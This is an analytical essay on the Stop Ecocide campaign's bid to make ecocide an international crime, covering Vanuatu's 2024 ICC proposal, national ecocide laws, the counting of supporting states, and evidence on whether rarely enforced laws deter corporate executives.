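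The survey does not show that many people are demanding the law, because it is easy to agree with a pollster that destroying nature should be criminal. Mehta says that legislation is "way ahead of public knowledge". She considers this a nice position to be in, and for much of the work it probably is, because a government can sponsor an amendment whether or not its voters have heard of ecocide. But public ignorance would become a problem if a mining country had to ratify the crime against the wishes of its mining companies.

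The side events probably did more to produce a sponsor. In December 2020 the Stop Ecocide Foundation and Vanuatu co-hosted another one at the Assembly (Jefferies, 2020, *ASP19 Side Event*). By then the foundation had appointed its expert panel, and France and Belgium had voiced support. At a side event, the campaign can meet legal advisers from many governments without asking them to take a position. A state co-host also makes the event look less like NGO lobbying. Repeated side events let the campaign build relationships with the small group of diplomats who deal with the court.

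### Polar bears and gavels

Stop Ecocide also has to persuade people to see nature as a victim of crime, and it does much of this through pictures. In *Polar bears and gavels*, Bertram and Hill (2024) examined 68 images that the organisation posted on Instagram and Twitter (now X) during 2022. They used visual content analysis, a method for systematically describing what pictures contain, to identify who or what appeared as the victim in each image, how the campaign framed the harm, and how it appealed to legal authority.

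They found that the campaign departs from the usual imagery of international criminal law by presenting animals and ecosystems as victims in their own right. But it also relies on stereotypes, and the images do not easily show slow damage such as the erosion of an ecosystem. In a summary of the study (Bertram and Hill 2024, in *Contemporary International Criminal Law After Critique Symposium*), they connected this to the legal scholar Randle DeFalco's argument that international criminal law favours spectacular violence over harm that builds up quietly. A campaign that wants to look as though it belongs at the ICC therefore has a reason to show sudden catastrophes, even though much of the worst damage to nature is gradual.

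Posters by the advertising agency St Luke's take the mixture of animals and courtrooms further. They show a deer, a mouse and other vulnerable animals in judges' robes in the ICC's colours, as LBBOnline's *This social campaign gives nature a voice* describes. The posters are memorable and easy to understand, but they don't show what ecocide looks like.

Bertram and Hill describe their study as limited and exploratory. It covers one organisation in one year and analyses the images without measuring how viewers reacted. It therefore cannot show whether a picture of a poisoned river would win more votes than one of a mouse in a wig, or whether images influenced any government.

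### Why small island states became sponsors

In 2019 Vanuatu, a country of about 80 islands and some 270,000 people, told the Assembly that it had suffered disasters "of unprecedented scale" over the previous four years (Chiarini 2024, *Seize the Moment*). Rising seas threaten Vanuatu and its neighbours, which have contributed very little to global warming. These states would mostly be victims of ecocide, and few of the executives who might be tried for it are their citizens.

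Small countries also have unusual influence at the ICC. Mehta told GJIA that the court's members have no Security Council and no vetoes, so small countries acting together have "significant leverage". She added that the large polluters outside the court cannot vote against the crime. She has looked for states that can act and left most of the big emitters for later.

Sponsoring the proposal is risky for small island states because they depend on larger countries for aid and trade, and some of those countries have oil, mining or farming companies that would dislike the crime. PINA's *Pacific islands submit court proposal for recognition of ecocide as a crime* (2024), a republished Guardian article, predicted fierce opposition, much of it behind the scenes because most countries would not want to oppose the crime openly. But a country that is losing land to the sea may think it has little to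 gain from staying quiet.

A more practical obstacle is a shortage of staff. At the 2019 side event, the speakers from Tuvalu and Kiribati stressed that small island states lacked the resources to investigate environmental crimes and needed outside help. Drafting an amendment to the Rome Statute and negotiating it with more than a hundred governments also takes specialised lawyers, and a mission with a handful of diplomats is unlikely to have them.

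A campaign can supply a state with legal expertise. Maddrick's article lists her as both diplomatic liaison at Stop Ecocide International and legal adviser on climate matters to Vanuatu's mission to the United Nations. This gave Vanuatu a lawyer who knew the subject and allowed the campaign to follow the diplomacy from inside. Tevi, who headed the mission, is also a director of Stop Ecocide's British company. Mehta describes the campaign's work more generally as briefing interested states, putting them in touch with one another and advising their diplomats and legal advisers.

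Vanuatu's record suggests that it is a willing partner, although such close ties invite the criticism that it is merely lending its name to an NGO. It has pursued several legal strategies on climate change, including the successful effort to obtain an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states. In September 2025, it told the General Assembly that the ICJ was "only one tool" and invited all states to join the ecocide proposal, according to the United Nations (2025). One could equally say that Vanuatu recruited Stop Ecocide. The same offer of free legal help would have been much less effective without such a partner.

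Vanuatu also kept using the definition, which its president, Nikenike Vurobaravu, quoted at the UN General Assembly in 2022. In 2024, the ICC's prosecutors consulted the public on how to pursue environmental crimes under existing law. Tevi replied that existing law was inadequate and that the Statute needed a crime of ecocide.

However, the crime may do little about climate change, Vanuatu's main grievance. Chiarini, who supports the proposal, thinks it is unclear how the definition would cover climate change. A prosecutor would have to link one person's decisions to severe damage caused by the combined emissions of millions of people. Even if Vanuatu does not expect convictions for climate damage, it may value the law for deterring other kinds of destruction, expressing a moral judgement or adding pressure in climate talks.

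### The proposal of September 2024

On 9 September 2024 Vanuatu, with Fiji and Samoa as co-sponsors, proposed the crime of ecocide to the Working Group on Amendments, where ICC members discuss possible changes to the Statute before the Assembly decides whether to take them up. The text, printed in the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024), repeats almost exactly the panel's definition and its changes to the preamble and the list of crimes.

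In November Vanuatu added a draft of the Elements of Crimes, which tell judges what a prosecutor must prove. The panel had not supplied one. In the draft, "acts" include failures to act and damage that builds up through repeated conduct. Under its commentary, reckless disregard covers people who fail even to consider whether the harm is excessive, as well as those who consider it and carry on. An executive who knew that a dam would probably fail could therefore not escape liability by refusing to read the estimate of the damage.

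The commentary also includes reassurances for governments. It explains that the crime would exclude necessary but damaging activities, such as producing food or energy, if they were legal, socially beneficial, responsibly run and less harmful than the available alternatives. It also suggests that the Assembly could allow for a defence of mistake of law, for example for an executive who reasonably relied on a permit from an agency that had no power to issue it.

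The proposal's formal status is less clear than the headlines implied. The amendment procedure under Article 121 starts only when a state sends its text to the UN Secretary-General. Bertram wrote in a policy brief that the three states submitted their proposal to the Secretary-General on 9 September. The campaign was more careful in its announcement, which PINA carried, writing that the sponsors had notified the Secretary-General and submitted the proposal to the working group. Vanuatu (2024) mentioned only the working group in its statement to the Assembly that December.

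The working group's rules encourage states to show it a text before they formally submit it for circulation, and Chiarini thinks the sponsors did this. The group's report supports him, because it lists ecocide separately from the proposals that the Secretary-General had passed on and records that the Assembly's secretariat circulated the text. By contrast, when Vanuatu and four other states proposed an amendment on aggression in April 2025, the Secretary-General circulated it expressly under Article 121, as the United Nations' *Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu* (2025) shows. The ecocide proposal was official in that three governments had put a complete text before the court's members, but it had probably not yet started the procedure that leads to a vote.

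A proposal that reaches the working group may still go no further. In 2024 the group still had amendments before it that the Secretary-General had transmitted in 2014. Trinidad and Tobago, South Africa and Kenya each had a proposal on the agenda and chose not to present it at either of that year's meetings. Philippe Sands nevertheless told the Guardian he was "100 percent certain" that the court would eventually recognise ecocide. He had been sceptical at first, but by then he had co-written the definition.

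Hwang notes in *Will Environmental Destruction be Punished as a Crime of Ecocide Soon?* that the Democratic Republic of Congo joined the three Pacific states later in 2024. According to Mehta, its government wanted to protect its threatened rainforests. The country was not on Maddrick's list of 35, which suggests that motions or questions in its own parliament did little to win its support. Unlike the first sponsors, Congo has a huge mining industry, and an ecocide law could put people in that industry on trial. Its support is therefore better evidence than Samoa's that a government will back the crime when it has something to lose.

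## How far has the campaign got, and how much of that did it cause?

In 2021 Mehta hoped that ecocide would become an international crime "ideally within five years". The five years ended in mid-2026, and the ICC's members still have not voted on the proposal. The campaign has done better in national law. In 2026 an ecocide offence took effect in Belgium, Mauritius created one, and Croatia's government sent one to parliament. But governments often use the word "ecocide" and leave out much of the panel's definition, and Stop Ecocide did little or nothing to bring about several ecocide laws.

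### Waiting behind aggression

The working group made no decision on ecocide in 2024. According to the ICC Assembly of States Parties, it recommended regular meetings throughout 2025, which might have given Vanuatu a chance to build support. However, a later Assembly report shows that the group spent at least its first five meetings of 2025 on the crime of aggression. Five states, including Vanuatu, wanted to bring the court's jurisdiction over aggression into line with its jurisdiction over the other crimes. Vanuatu therefore helped to delay its own ecocide proposal, which is still waiting.

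The aggression amendment had advantages that ecocide lacks, since the crime was already in the Statute and Germany was a sponsor. Most members present at a special session in July 2025 supported it, according to *Outcome of the Special Session* by the Global Institute for the Prevention of Aggression (GIPA), which lobbied for the amendment. It still failed because France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Japan and others resisted it. The Assembly of States Parties (2025) afterwards discussed holding a two-day meeting in 2027 and a special session in 2029. ASIL reported that the members also set up a subgroup on aggression. GIPA's *Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Amendments* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the subgroup was still hearing from experts on how the Statute defines the crime.

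Mehta disputes that progress has been slow. She told The Brussels Times that the initiative had advanced "at rocket speed", because the term was virtually unknown a few years earlier and there was now a proposal to amend the Statute. She also said that the working group had been focusing on aggression, which the official documents confirm. Her claim of rapid progress is fair for the period up to September 2024, but since then the proposal has gained supporters without advancing at the ICC.

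After adoption, the campaign would face another long wait for ratification. In 2019 the members made it a war crime to starve civilians in a civil war. Hardly any government defends this practice, yet only 18 states had ratified the amendment by November 2024. The 2017 amendments banning certain weapons had between 20 and 22 ratifications each. The low numbers presumably reflect inertia more than opposition, and an ecocide amendment would face both.

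Weiss, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Paper on Ecocide for presentation at the ICCBA General Assembly*, reported that some experts expect formal adoption in 2030. They wrote for the ICC Bar Association, which represents lawyers who practise at the court, and they favour the crime. They expect ecocide to be adopted more easily than aggression, which by their count took 60 years to define and include in the Rome Statute. But 2030 looks optimistic, because a special session on aggression is planned for 2029. Sponsors would also need 84 votes, and since the proposal was made, only six members have sponsored it or openly declared support for the crime.

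### A court under sanctions

On 9 October 2026 the United States announced sanctions against the whole court, due to take effect on 7 April 2027. The announcement left the court in "survival mode", according to *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026). The sanctions overshadowed the Assembly's annual session, which opened on 30 November and usually deals with procedural matters, according to *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (van den Berg, 2026). After a week of negotiations, the members unanimously agreed to set up a contact group of up to 11 states, whose first priority is to get the sanctions lifted. They did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political or military leaders, van den Berg reported.

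Diplomats who are trying to save the court have little time to work on a new crime, and some may not want to add one. Weiss and colleagues concluded that the court was "not well-equipped" to take on ecocide even before the October announcement. It would need environmental scientists and forensic ecologists, and it was already short of money. They still urged the Bar Association to support recognising the crime, partly because they think ICC recognition would help national courts prosecute ecocide committed abroad.

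The main US demand could do more lasting damage to the idea. The US wants ICC members to amend the Rome Statute so that the court can never try a citizen of a non-member state, wherever the crime takes place, according to Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (2026). If the members agreed, the court could not try an American or Chinese executive who ruined a river in Congo. It also could not try most of the people who run leading AI companies, so an AI risk crime at the ICC would lose much of its purpose.

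Supporters could instead seek a separate ecocide court. This might attract states that are wary of expanding the ICC, as Weiss and colleagues point out, but it would need a new treaty, new funding and the same cooperation from governments. Rohini Mehta's *Criminalising Catastrophe* (2026) describes a different plan, by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) and the American branch of the International Law Association, to add "environmental destruction" to a planned convention on crimes against humanity. The convention would oblige states to prosecute such crimes at home. This avoids the ICC's troubles, but prosecutors would still have to prove an attack on civilians.

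### What governments have enacted

National and regional lawmakers have moved faster than the ICC, though mostly towards narrower offences.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Compared with the 2021 text | Prosecutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, Article 94 of the new penal code | In force since 1 September 2026 | Narrower. The act must be unlawful and must cause damage that is severe, widespread *and* long-term. | None known |
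| Mauritius, national offence | Enacted by April 2026 | Same name. The maximum sentence is 10 years, against 30 years or life at the ICC. | None known |
| Croatia, proposed Article 214a | Government approved the bill in September 2026; parliament has yet to pass it | Same name. The government says it targets the most severe destruction. | Not yet possible |
| EU Environmental Crime Directive | Adopted in April 2024; states had until 21 May 2026 to implement it | "Ecocide" appears only in the preamble. The act must break environmental rules and cause the damage. | Only under national laws |
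| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since 3 December 2025 | Does not use the word. The act must be intentional and cause the damage. | Only under national laws |

Much of what is known about the newest laws comes from the campaign. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* is the source for the entries on Mauritius and Croatia and for the date Belgium's code took effect.

Belgium is the clearest case of a government that used the word "ecocide" but weakened the offence. A person can go to prison for up to 20 years, but only for deliberately breaking the law while knowing that the act causes the damage. Belgium's regions also regulate most environmental matters, so within the country the federal offence covers little beyond areas such as the North Sea and nuclear waste.

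Under the panel's definition, the mining executive who ignored warnings about her dam could be guilty even if the dam held. She would not be guilty under Belgian law, or of the most serious offence in the EU directive or the Council of Europe convention, because all three require actual damage. Lawmakers have tended to drop endangerment, the feature that an AI risk crime would need most.

EU member states can also easily comply with the EU directive without creating a crime called ecocide. It requires heavier penalties for "qualified" offences, meaning environmental crimes that destroy an ecosystem or do widespread and lasting damage to one. According to the preamble, these include conduct "comparable to 'ecocide'". In May 2026 the German government published a draft law to implement the directive without a separate ecocide offence, and the Greens and the Left Party called for one. More ecocide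 bills are pending in other countries. Two committees of Argentina's Senate approved one in June 2026, but it still had to pass both chambers.

The most used ecocide law is Ukraine's, which dates from 2001. Ukrainian prosecutors have investigated the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 under it. Weiss and colleagues noted that ICC prosecutors had not charged anyone with an environmental crime in more than twenty years, and thought that the existing environmental war crime would have allowed prosecutors to consider charges over Kakhovka.

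### Has the norm tipped?

Finnemore and Sikkink's rough threshold of a third would be 42 ICC members. Whether ecocide is near that number depends almost entirely on what one counts.

| What counts as adopting the norm | ICC members | Share of 125 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsoring the ICC proposal | 4 | 3% |
| Sponsoring it, or openly declaring support since September 2024 | 6 | 5% |
| Having an ecocide offence in national law | 8 | 6% |
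| Any of the above | 14 | 11% |
| Any of the above, or having to implement the EU directive | about 37 | 30% |
| Appearing on one of three lists of interested countries | at most 70 | 56% |

The four sponsors are Vanuatu, Fiji, Samoa and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Weiss and colleagues add Nigeria, the Republic of Congo and Burundi as declared supporters, but Burundi left the ICC in 2017 and cannot vote there. The eight ICC members with national ecocide offences are Belgium, France, Mauritius, Ukraine, Georgia, Moldova, Armenia and Tajikistan. One could argue for adding a country or two with similar laws under other names, but this would not change the overall conclusion.

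The last row is a deliberately generous count. It adds the 35 countries on Maddrick's list of public discussions, 18 governments that Mehta counted as new supporters after a vote at the IUCN in October 2025, and the 17 states of the Congo Basin Climate Commission, which called that December for ecocide to become an international crime. Some countries appear more than once, and others don't belong to the ICC.

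Probably the most reasonable count is the 14 states that have either legislated against ecocide or called for an international crime of ecocide. That is a third of the number the theory requires. The count gets close to the threshold only if it includes EU countries whose governments may never have meant to endorse ecocide. Even 14 overstates the campaign's influence, since five of those states adopted their laws before Stop Ecocide existed.

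Adoption has also been too slow to look like a cascade. Between 1990 and 2003, about ten countries, nearly all former Soviet republics, put ecocide in their criminal codes. France, Belgium and Mauritius are the only ICC members in the table to have done so since 2021. The earlier laws probably spread because the former Soviet states shared a model criminal code, and they did not lead countries elsewhere to follow. This is a reason for caution about the model law on ecocide that experts from 14 Latin American countries launched in October 2026, because governments can copy a shared text into their codes without caring about enforcing it.

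Votes by several states at once are better evidence of how a norm is spreading, because governments have to take a side. According to Mehta, the IUCN vote was the first such vote on ecocide. Of the 46 states that voted, more supported the resolution than abstained, and only a handful objected. She named Oman, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Norway as opponents. Only Norway belongs to the ICC, so opposition may be weaker there than in a forum open to every country. But a government gives up nothing by supporting a conservation body's resolution, and the many abstentions suggest that a two-thirds majority at the ICC is a long way off.

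### What would have happened without the campaign?

The campaign has its strongest claim to credit for the ICC proposal. Vanuatu submitted the panel's text almost unchanged and had the campaign's legal help. Kauffman, Haas and colleagues (2026), who run the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, also list the Promise Institute and the University of London's Human Rights Consortium as involved. Vanuatu was already looking for legal responses to climate change and might well have kept discussing ecocide without the campaign. But it probably would not have had a complete amendment ready by 2024 if the foundation had not paid for one.

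Stop Ecocide did not cause the oldest ecocide laws, which came well before Higgins began her campaign. A background note to the IUCN resolution lists such laws in Vietnam from 1990, Uzbekistan from 1994 and Russia from 1996. The word "ecocide" was therefore less obscure than Mehta suggests, at least among people who write criminal codes.

France's law also had a different origin. The citizens' convention voted for an ecocide crime in June 2020, five months before the foundation announced its panel. Its members wanted to tie the crime to "planetary boundaries", scientific estimates of how much disruption the Earth's natural systems can absorb, which the panel's definition does not mention. The government instead chose a *délit*, a class of offence less serious than a crime in French law, for intentional pollution whose serious effects are likely to last at least seven years. Parliament passed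 it in the summer of 2021, just after the panel had published its text, but the law follows the structure of France's ordinary pollution offences. The panel therefore deserves hardly any credit for the law, though the wider movement deserves some for the word "ecocide", because allies of Stop Ecocide had promoted the idea in France.

The European Commission had already decided to replace the EU's old directive on environmental crime, which had led to few convictions, so the EU would have a new directive even without Stop Ecocide and its parliamentary allies. The Commission's proposal left out ecocide. The European Parliament wanted it included, and the reference in the preamble was the compromise. Stop Ecocide and its allies can plausibly claim credit for that reference, and perhaps for some influence on the heavier penalties for the worst damage.

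The campaign's effect in Belgium is harder to judge. The Belgian government had voiced support for an international crime by December 2020, before there was a definition to copy, and the Greens were in the governing coalition when parliament approved the penal code containing the ecocide offence. The campaign gave the Greens a respectable text and a list of eminent lawyers who supported it. But the offence uses the damage test from the Rome Statute's existing war crime of environmental damage, not the panel's test. The campaign probably made it easier for the Greens to win an ecocide law, but their place in government probably mattered more.

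Mauritius and Croatia acted after the campaign had made the word familiar, but both had other reasons to legislate. In 2020 the bulk carrier *Wakashio* ran aground off Mauritius and spilled about 1,000 tonnes of oil near the island's reefs. Croatia's government approved its bill four months after the deadline for the EU directive, so it may have added ecocide to changes it had to make anyway. The campaign's influence is more plausible in Africa. The Democratic Republic of Congo joined the sponsors of Vanuatu's proposal within weeks, and in July 2025 the continent's environment ministers made considering ecocide law a priority for 2025–27. Neither had an obvious text to support before Vanuatu's.

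The campaign's news reports link to official documents for many of their claims, but they make progress look broader than it is. In autumn 2026, Stop Ecocide International's *Where Ecocide Law Is Happening* listed six items as the latest global news. Two of them, both dated 19 September, appear to describe the same decision by one Danish party. Another reports Iran's call to make ecocide an international crime, but Iran is not an ICC member and has no vote on the amendment.

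Supporters outside the campaign exaggerate too. Weiss and colleagues wrote that the Council of Europe's convention "includes ecocide", but The Brussels Times reported that the text does not explicitly enshrine the term. The popular figure of 72% support across the G20 can also mislead. According to the IUCN's note, those respondents agreed that approving or permitting projects that cause severe environmental harm should be a crime, which is quite different from agreeing that their governments should amend the Rome Statute.

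## Can a rarely enforced crime change what companies do?

If the ICC's members made ecocide a crime, the court would try very few people for it. Campaigners argue that the law would still change how companies behave, because executives would drop destructive projects to avoid even being suspected of an international crime. This may well happen in some cases. But research on corporate crime gives the idea little support, and no study has yet shown that ecocide law changed how any company behaves.

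### Why campaigners expect it to work

Kate Mackintosh and other members of the expert panel argued in Project Syndicate in 2021 that ecocide law could deter better than the laws against genocide and war crimes "because it is largely a corporate offense". A company's value depends on its reputation and on investors' confidence, so executives would have a strong incentive not to end up "in the same dock as a war criminal". They hoped that the deterrent effect would begin "long before the law does", as companies came to expect the law.

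Mackintosh's speech to a UN forum in Geneva, *Back to Business* (2025), put more weight on personal liability. A company can pay a fine out of its profits and hire others to handle compliance, but a director who knowingly approves a disastrous project cannot pass on a prison sentence. Mehta told GJIA that executives would therefore ask whether they could be personally liable before approving a major project. Stop Ecocide International's *What Is Ecocide Law?* describes a "double layer of deterrence", in which executives stand to lose their freedom and good name, and companies stand to lose their reputation.

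*Ecocide Law for the Paris Agreement* (2023) explains why a law might have an effect before it exists. Oil fields and mines make their money over decades, so investors must consider future laws. Suppose half of a mine's expected profit comes after its tenth year, and investors see a 20% chance that an ecocide law will have closed it by then. Its expected profit falls by 10% today, which is enough to stop a marginal project but not a very profitable one. This works only for projects that would still be running when the law took effect, because criminal law does not normally apply to past conduct. A company with a shorter project might hurry to finish it.

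Mackintosh accepts that most companies will never come close to committing ecocide. The law would have to influence the few that might, which are presumably those with the most to gain from destructive projects.

### From the statute book to the boardroom

A criminal law could influence a company through at least five channels, each of which depends on different people.

| Channel | How it would change a decision | What it needs |
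|---|---|---|
| Fear of prosecution | An executive drops a project to stay out of prison. | A court with jurisdiction and a prosecutor who might bring a case |
| Reputation | A company avoids conduct that could get it linked to an atrocity crime. | Investors or customers who would punish "ecocide" more than they already punish pollution |
| Lenders and insurers | A bank or insurer refuses the project or charges more for it. | Financiers who fear losses or criticism, and no rivals willing to replace them |
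| Internal legal advice | The company's lawyers warn the board and ask for changes. | A definition clear enough to apply, and a board that listens |
| Employees' sense of right and wrong | Engineers refuse the work or report it. | Staff who know about the law, accept its moral judgement and can afford to act on it |

Of the ways a criminal law can influence companies, only fear of prosecution depends directly on enforcement, but enforcement affects most of the others too. A bank's lawyers, for example, will want to know how likely a case is before they advise against a loan. Banks can also act on a moral judgement or to protect their image, as some did when they stopped financing makers of banned weapons.

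Legal advice might give executives a strong reason to avoid dangerous projects, even if prosecutions are rare. Under the panel's definition, a prosecutor has to prove that the accused knew about the danger, and a written warning from the company's own lawyers would be excellent evidence of that. Unfortunately, this also gives executives a reason not to ask for advice. The Promise Institute's *The Crime of Ecocide Through Human Rights* (2022) suggests that companies could learn how to avoid charges from the UN's standards on human rights "due diligence", the checks a company makes for harm it might cause. Lawyers would then have a procedure to recommend, though a company can follow a procedure on paper without changing the project.

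The crime's influence on companies through their employees is the closest to a purely expressive effect. Hamilton considers expressive power the only certain benefit of international criminal law, but she somewhat doubts that it alone justifies the effort of criminalising ecocide.

### An executive weighs the risk

Imagine again the chief executive whose engineers tell her that a waste dam will probably fail. She will earn a $1 million bonus if she keeps it in use. She thinks a conviction, with prison and the end of her career, would be as bad as losing $50 million, and she puts the chance of one at 1 in 1,000. The expected cost to her is

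0.001 × $50 million = $50,000.

The bonus is twenty times larger, so she keeps using the dam. Fear of prosecution would stop her only if the chance of conviction were above 2%. Mackintosh is right that the company cannot serve her sentence for her, but an extra $50,000 in pay would compensate her for such a small risk.

Reputation can change the result because an accusation is much more likely than a conviction. Suppose she sees a 10% chance that the dam will lead to a public scandal in which people accuse her of ecocide, and that this would cost her $10 million in future earnings and standing. The expected cost is now

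0.001 × $50 million + 0.10 × $10 million = $1.05 million.

She closes the dam, and about 95% of the deterrent comes from reputation. On these numbers, the campaign is right that a law can work with almost no convictions.

But not all of this is due to the law. If the dam poisoned a river, people would blame her whether or not it was legally ecocide. Suppose the scandal would cost her $8 million without the law. Her expected loss would then be $800,000, and the law raises it to $1.05 million. The law therefore changes her decision only if her bonus is between those two figures. With a smaller bonus she would close the dam anyway, and with a larger one she would keep it despite the law. The campaign's argument depends on how much extra damage the word "ecocide" does to a reputation, which nobody has measured.

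The formula also assumes that a small chance of a severe punishment deters as much as a larger chance of a mild one, which is probably not true of real offenders. Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, describe a growing consensus among criminologists that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. A crime that carries a possible life sentence but hardly ever goes to trial would therefore probably deter less than the formula predicts. They also cite research in which the social consequences of a conviction deterred people at least as much as the legal ones. That helps the campaign's case, although the people studied were still imagining a conviction.

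### Inspections, punishments and laws

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the broadest review of what deters corporate crime. Its search of 41 databases and other sources found 265 eligible studies of offences such as price-fixing, pollution and breaches of safety rules. Some studies used official records of violations, while others asked people what they would do in an invented situation. The review averaged the results separately for new laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these.

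Sixteen of their 25 averages pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. All four involved regulatory policy or a combination of measures. The table gives the main results from studies that compared companies or people at one point in time. Positive numbers mean less offending.

| What the authorities did | Whose offending | Estimates averaged | Average effect | Significant? |
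|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed a law | Companies | 5 | 0.02 standard deviations | Narrowly not |
| Punished offenders | Individuals | 11 | Correlation of 0.03 | No |
| Punished offenders | Companies | 10 | Correlation of 0.08 | No |
| Regulated, for example by inspecting | Individuals | 2 | Correlation of 0.10 | Yes |
| Regulated, for example by inspecting | Companies | 8 | 0.87 standard deviations | Yes |
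| Regulated, for example by inspecting | Companies | 18 | Correlation of −0.06 | No |
| Combined several measures | Individuals | 5 | Correlation of 0.10 | Yes |
| Combined several measures | Companies | 6 | Correlation of 0.11 | Yes |

These effects are mostly tiny. A correlation of 0.1 means that differences in enforcement account for about 1% of the variation in offending. The one large effect, for regulation of companies, comes from studies that compared groups of firms. A bigger set of studies using correlations found a slight correlation in the opposite direction. One possible reason is that inspectors visit the worst offenders most often, which would make inspections look useless or even harmful. Simpson and colleagues suggested that too much regulation might provoke defiance, but they called this conjecture.

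The evidence on punishing individual managers is particularly disappointing for the campaign, which relies heavily on personal liability. Across 17 estimates, the average effect of punishment on individuals' offending was close to zero. There were too few studies for the reviewers to estimate whether passing a law changes individual behaviour. Studies with weaker designs tended to find more deterrence, so the true effects may be even smaller.

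*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) repeated the analysis with 80 estimates from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, and again it did not do so consistently. The criminologist John Braithwaite, whose definition of corporate crime the 2014 review adopted, praised the new analysis in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but noted that the underlying studies had limitations for most of its tests.

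This research covers businesses and their managers, the people an ecocide law is meant to influence. But most corporate offences are far less serious than ecocide, and none of the results isolates the effect of a crime that ranks alongside genocide. An executive who is not deterred by a pollution charge might still fear prosecution at the International Criminal Court. The reviews therefore do not refute the campaign, but they do suggest that an ecocide law would work better in addition to inspections and ordinary penalties than on its own. Stop Ecocide International similarly argues that criminal penalties would make companies take existing regulations more seriously. The law would probably achieve less in a country with weak environmental inspectors, although such a country may need the protection most.

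### Do polluters pay for a bad name?

Financial economists have used share prices to test whether breaking the law damages a company's reputation. When investors learn that a company has broken the law, its market value should fall by at least the fines and other legal costs they expect. Any further fall is a rough measure of lost reputation, because investors expect that customers, suppliers and lenders may now offer the company worse terms.

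*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) applied this method to American companies. According to Mirova's summary, it collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, measured how share prices moved over two days around the first press report, and compared the losses with fines in the 148 cases where the amount was known. Share prices fell, as Mehta says they would, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so little or none of the loss came from damage to reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reran the analysis and then repeated it with more recent cases. In the more recent cases, share prices fell less, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant on average.

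This weakens the claim that a rarely enforced crime would influence companies through their share prices. If investors react mainly to expected legal costs, a law that rarely leads to any will not worry them much. The ICC also cannot fine a company.

Markets can punish lawbreakers. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* found that when companies falsified their accounts, the loss of reputation was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. The size of that loss probably depends on who the victims are. Investors who have read false accounts have a reason to distrust the next set, whereas people downstream of a leaking mine may never buy anything from its owner. To cause a similar loss, an ecocide law would have to make investors care about harm to strangers and ecosystems, or expect the company's customers to care.

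BP's share price fell from $59.50 on the day of its Gulf of Mexico oil spill in April 2010 to $28.90 by the end of June (Flammer, 2012). The fall shows that investors take an environmental disaster seriously when they expect the company to pay for it. Campaigners could cite the fall, but it does not show that shame alone can halve a company's value, because BP also faced enormous clean-up and legal bills.

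The replication also partly supports the campaign. Brady and colleagues found that average legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the value of the companies that paid them. Stop Ecocide is therefore right that big companies can absorb fines more easily than before. This is a good argument for tougher penalties, including prison for executives, but it does not show that companies would respond to a crime that almost nobody prosecutes.

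Responsibility for a destructive project is often spread over boards, committees and managers, which makes it harder to convict any one of them. Even a successful prosecution might not hurt the company much. Killean warns that a company can distance itself from a convicted executive, and that a trial centred on one deviant individual may even rehabilitate the business. According to *Environmental violations in the power sector* (2026), earlier research found that companies often respond to misconduct by managing their reputations, but it is less clear whether they also change how they operate.

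### What the ICC has deterred so far

The ICC's existing crimes offer a different kind of evidence, because the court has tried so few people for them. Jo and Simmons used data from 1989 to 2011 on 101 countries that had had at least one civil war since 1945. They checked whether government forces and rebels deliberately killed fewer civilians after a country joined the court or after ICC prosecutors took action.

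After controlling for civil war, regime type and other factors, they estimated that government forces would kill about 53 civilians in a country that had ratified the Rome Statute for every 100 in one that had not. One additional preliminary examination, investigation or round of arrest warrants a year, sustained over three years, was associated with about 43% fewer of these killings. Countries that strengthened their own laws against international crimes also had fewer of them.

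Jo and Simmons attribute this partly to "prosecutorial deterrence", the fear of trial, and partly to "social deterrence", the fear of how other people will respond to a crime. They found that foreign aid reduced killing much more in countries that had joined the court, presumably because those governments feared losing the aid. The growth of human rights groups also had a much larger effect in member countries. The ecocide campaign hopes for a similar mechanism, in which the law gives outsiders a clear standard and they apply the pressure.

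The findings are open to dispute. Governments that join the court may be ones that would have behaved better anyway. Jo and Simmons tried to correct for this by comparing similar countries, but they acknowledge that they could not fully do so. OpenGlobalRights' *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first, law later* adds that atrocities in Libya and Sudan do not count against their finding on ratification, because neither country had joined, although the court was active in both. In 2017 Jo and Simmons corrected an error in their data on rebels. The court's actions still seemed to reduce killing by rebels, but only weakly, and ratification was now associated with *more* of it. According to Just Security, a 2023 study found that the court deters rebels better than governments, the reverse of what Jo and Simmons had concluded.

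Individual cases are also hard to interpret. Jo and Simmons thought that the M23 rebels in Congo had moderated their conduct after the court convicted Thomas Lubanga, the leader of another Congolese rebel group, in 2012. But *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (Dancy, 2024) cites research finding that M23's child recruitment and atrocities increased around the time of the conviction. Violence fell after another leader, Bosco Ntaganda, surrendered in 2013. Dancy also reports that joining the court made little difference to how state forces behaved in Kenya, but that killings and repression there declined after prosecutors opened an investigation.

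Dancy believes that international courts prevent violence mainly by expressing norms and only sometimes by deterring people. In his theory, judges express a norm by sentencing people. He found less atrocity over time in countries whose nationals had received more and longer sentences from international courts. If he is right, a law that never leads to sentences may lack even this expressive effect.

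Business executives should be easier to deter than warlords in some respects, because they have lawyers, comfortable lives and other ways to make money. *Effective Threat Ineffective Action* (2026) describes a regime that ignored a step by ICC prosecutors in 2020 because it had already staked its survival on repression and staying in power. A mining executive can close a dam without fear of being overthrown, but executives of a company whose only valuable asset is a destructive project may feel similarly trapped.

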